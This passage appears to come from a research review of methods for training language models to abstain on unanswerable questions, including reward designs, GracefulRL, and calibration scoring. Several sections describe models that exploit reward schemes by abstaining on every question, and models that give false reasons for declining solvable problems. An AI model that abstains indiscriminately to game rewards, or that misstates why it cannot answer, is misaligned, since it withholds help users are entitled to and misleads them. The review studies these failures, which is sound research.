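The smallest model hardly changed until 30% of its training problems were unsolvable. After training, the three Qwen models scored 7 to 10 points lower on a set of 40 competition problems. When half the training problems were unsolvable, the Llama model's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from 36% to 25%. Faulty labels may explain some of the models' failures to answer solvable problems, because o3-mini had altered only about 87% of a checked sample correctly.

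Shi and colleagues also report that the training transferred to factual questions. On the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, such as where all the aliens are, the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models declined 1% and 9% before training and 94% and 99% after it. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But they did not test the models on factual questions that have answers, and a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%.

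### Questions about a particular time

Zhou and colleagues used TimeQA, in which a model reads a long text and answers questions such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but the expected reply was "No Answer" because Karina had divorced in 1965. That label can mean either that nobody fits or that the text doesn't give the answer, so a model trained on it doesn't learn to tell the two cases apart.

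Researchers trained a small Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters), first on worked examples from OpenAI's o1 and then with reinforcement learning. It gave exactly the expected reply to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, better than GPT-4o (40.0% and 30.0%) but slightly worse than o4-mini (44.1% and 37.1%). Compared with fine-tuning on examples alone, adding reinforcement learning improved abstention on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the model rarely abstained and answered many more of the unanswerable questions.

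The reward may partly explain this. A right answer could earn 2 points and a right abstention only 1. Suppose a model assigns probability $q$ to the question having no answer and the remaining probability to a single answer. Answering earns $2(1-q)$ on average and abstaining earns $q$, so the model should abstain only when $q$ is above two thirds.

The share of unanswerable questions in the training data also affected how often the model abstained. When the share was 12.4%, the model rarely abstained, and when it was 50%, the model abstained on everything. The second result makes sense because replying "No Answer" to every question in an evenly split set earns an average of half a point per question. A model that always answers would have to get every answerable question exactly right to match that.

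The model's training also transferred badly to other subjects. After reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions, it almost stopped abstaining on questions from SQuAD 2.0. Its correct abstentions on the 1,531 unanswerable questions fell from 1,266 to 11, and its wrong abstentions on answerable ones fell from 1,047 to 4. Fine-tuning a larger Qwen model on examples had the opposite effect, raising its correct abstentions from 193 to 1,062 and its wrong ones from 19 to 330.

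The conflict with Shi and colleagues' results may therefore be less serious than it looks. In both studies, training on one subject strongly changed how often a model abstained on another. Neither shows that reinforcement learning made the model better at telling which questions in the new subject had answers.

### Partial credit for abstaining

Giving $c$ points for an abstention is equivalent to the penalty described above, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above $c$. In practice, the usual training methods can teach a model to abstain every time under this reward. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* demonstrates this with a program that moves through a maze. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and reaching an easy "safe" square earned 0.4. The program initially reached the goal about 20% of the time, so heading for the safe square earned about twice as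 much on average as trying for the goal. Within a few training steps it went to the safe square every time, and it never learned to solve mazes. Similarly, a small language model trained on mathematics problems learned to abstain on all of them.

A model in this state can't easily recover. Reinforcement learning works from the replies the model produces, and a model that nearly always abstains produces almost no correct answers to reinforce. The paper's method, GracefulRL, avoids this by maximizing a different quantity,

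$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of a right answer and $p_E$ the probability of a wrong one. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so a drop in $p_S$ from 2% to 1% costs as much as a drop from 100% to 50%. Training therefore strongly resists losing the last few correct answers.

This change has the side effect of encouraging some guessing. Suppose a model would be right with probability $q$ if it attempted a question. When $q$ is at least $c$, the expression is highest if the model always answers, as intended. But when $q$ is lower, the expression is highest if the model answers a share $(1-c)/(1-q)$ of the time, rather than never. With $c = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, that means guessing a quarter of the time.

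The main experiment trained two Qwen3 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using five values of $c$ at once. An instruction after each problem indicated how cautious to be, from "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" ($c = 0$) to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" ($c = 0.8$). On problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, the most cautious instruction cut the larger model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

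That is a large improvement for anyone who can't check the answers. The figures imply that the model abstained on at least 73% of the problems and that at most two thirds of the answers it gave were right. With a strict threshold of 0.8, at least 80% of those answers would have been right. Some of the shortfall may come from the guessing that the method allows, and the rest from overconfidence on unusually hard problems.

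Training a model to abstain doesn't always reduce the number of correct answers. In Minesweeper, a model trained with half a point for stopping safely won 77.4% of its games and hit a mine in 6.0%, while one trained only to win won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%.

The larger model's caution also carried over to AbstentionBench. Its F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.472 with $c = 0.2$ to 0.677 with $c = 0.8$, compared with 0.590 for the standard instruction-following version of the same model. F1 takes wrong abstentions into account, so this is better evidence of transfer than the results on SelfAware. But because the model had trained only on solvable problems, its written reasons for abstaining were its own limits, such as being unable to recall a technique or having no time left, rather than the lack of any known answer.

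### Training a model to give the reason

In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained models to explain why a question has no answer. One example is the question of which animal is on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy. The ornament is a fruit, so a good reply corrects the question's false assumption instead of just declining to answer.

They started with only 20 handwritten pairs of questions, in which one question had an answer and the other did not. The pairs covered four types: incomplete, about the future, based on a false assumption, and ambiguous. The rest of the method uses the model itself:

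1. The model rewrites 5,568 ordinary questions as unanswerable ones, using the handwritten pairs as a guide.
2. Researchers tell it what is wrong with each new question, show it the original, and have it write a reply that explains the problem.
3. The model scores how much each new question and reply differ from the original pair, and the researchers discard those that are too similar.
4. They fine-tune the model on the rest, then repeat the process with the improved model.

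After three rounds of training, two 7-billion-parameter models recognized unanswerable questions better than before in all four categories. They also generally did better than models trained with R-Tuning.

The third step is the weak point because a question can differ a lot from the original and still have an answer. If it does, the model learns to give a convincing explanation for a gap that doesn't exist. For a question about sources, that explanation would be a false statement that the sources are silent. Models already make similar mistakes. In the logic experiment by Ling and colleagues, when models abstained on solvable problems, the reason they gave was nearly always that the problem was unanswerable.

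To train a model to say that its sources don't answer a question, researchers would need examples in which someone has checked why the answer is missing. They could delete the only sentence in a document that names a physician, then train the model to reply that the document doesn't name him. They could also ask whether someone belonged to a group and show the model a list of members that omits that person. They would reward "no" when the list is described as a complete register and "unknown" when the same list is described as a selection.

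The reward could then depend on whether the model's reason for not answering is true. Suppose a model earned 1 point for correctly saying that the sources are silent, $c$ points for saying "I don't know", and nothing for wrongly saying that the sources are silent. A model with no answer to offer would score highest on average by saying that the sources are silent if the probability that they are was above $c$, and "I don't know" otherwise. None of the methods above uses such a reward. Using it for questions answered from memory would require a large set of facts that specialists have searched for without success, and checking even a few hundred would take a lot of work.

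### What developers ask of their models

Kalai and colleagues write that, as of April 2026, OpenAI specified only a vague ranking for its models, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Three of the four researchers had worked at OpenAI.

The ranking doesn't determine when a model should abstain. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, any value of $c$ between 0 and 1 is consistent with the ranking, so a model could follow it by answering whenever it is 10% sure or by waiting until it is 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that no single value would suit every use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic instead asks the model to be calibrated, expressing no more and no less confidence than it has.

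Under both rules, as described here, "no answer" can mean either that the model doesn't know or that nobody recorded the answer. A calibrated model should distinguish the two, because it would need good grounds to be confident that nobody had recorded something.

Results that developers publish don't reveal how well models manage this, because SimpleQA, like AA-Omniscience, consists of questions with documented answers.

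### The case for a qualified best guess

A developer who sets the confidence threshold at 75% decides for every user that an answer with a 70% chance of being right isn't worth hearing. Someone playing a quiz would want that answer, but someone measuring medicine wouldn't. If the model gives its best guess along with its confidence, each user can decide whether to rely on it. A vaguer answer can also be more helpful than none. "Sometime in autumn" is correct for Adam Kalai's birthday and would help a friend planning a party more than "I don't know" would.

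Researchers can train for this directly. In one method, which *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* uses for comparison, a model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$y - (y - q)^2.$$

A wrong answer scores −0.81 if the model gives it with 90% confidence and −0.01 if it gives it with 10% confidence. The model's average score is highest when it reports its real chance of being right. In the mathematics experiments, however, discarding this model's low-confidence answers left fewer right answers and more wrong ones than using GracefulRL to train a model to abstain.

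This method can't be applied to a question on which every source is silent, because nobody can say whether $y$ is 1 or 0. The model could still report a confidence, but only by extrapolating from questions that have answers, and nobody could check it. Confidence can also become less reliable in later training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but not after reinforcement learning.

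Whether a guess is worth giving therefore depends on the evidence for it. The usual terms of similar contracts can support a prediction about a gap in a contract, as in Arbel and Hoffman's experiment. If the town's accounts are damaged but most towns of its size in the region paid a physician, "probably yes" is a fair inference, provided the reply makes clear that the accounts don't settle the question. Names are harder to guess because there are many possibilities and usually no evidence favouring one of them. For example, "Genesis doesn't name Noah's wife" is a better answer without the addition "but she may have been called Sarah".
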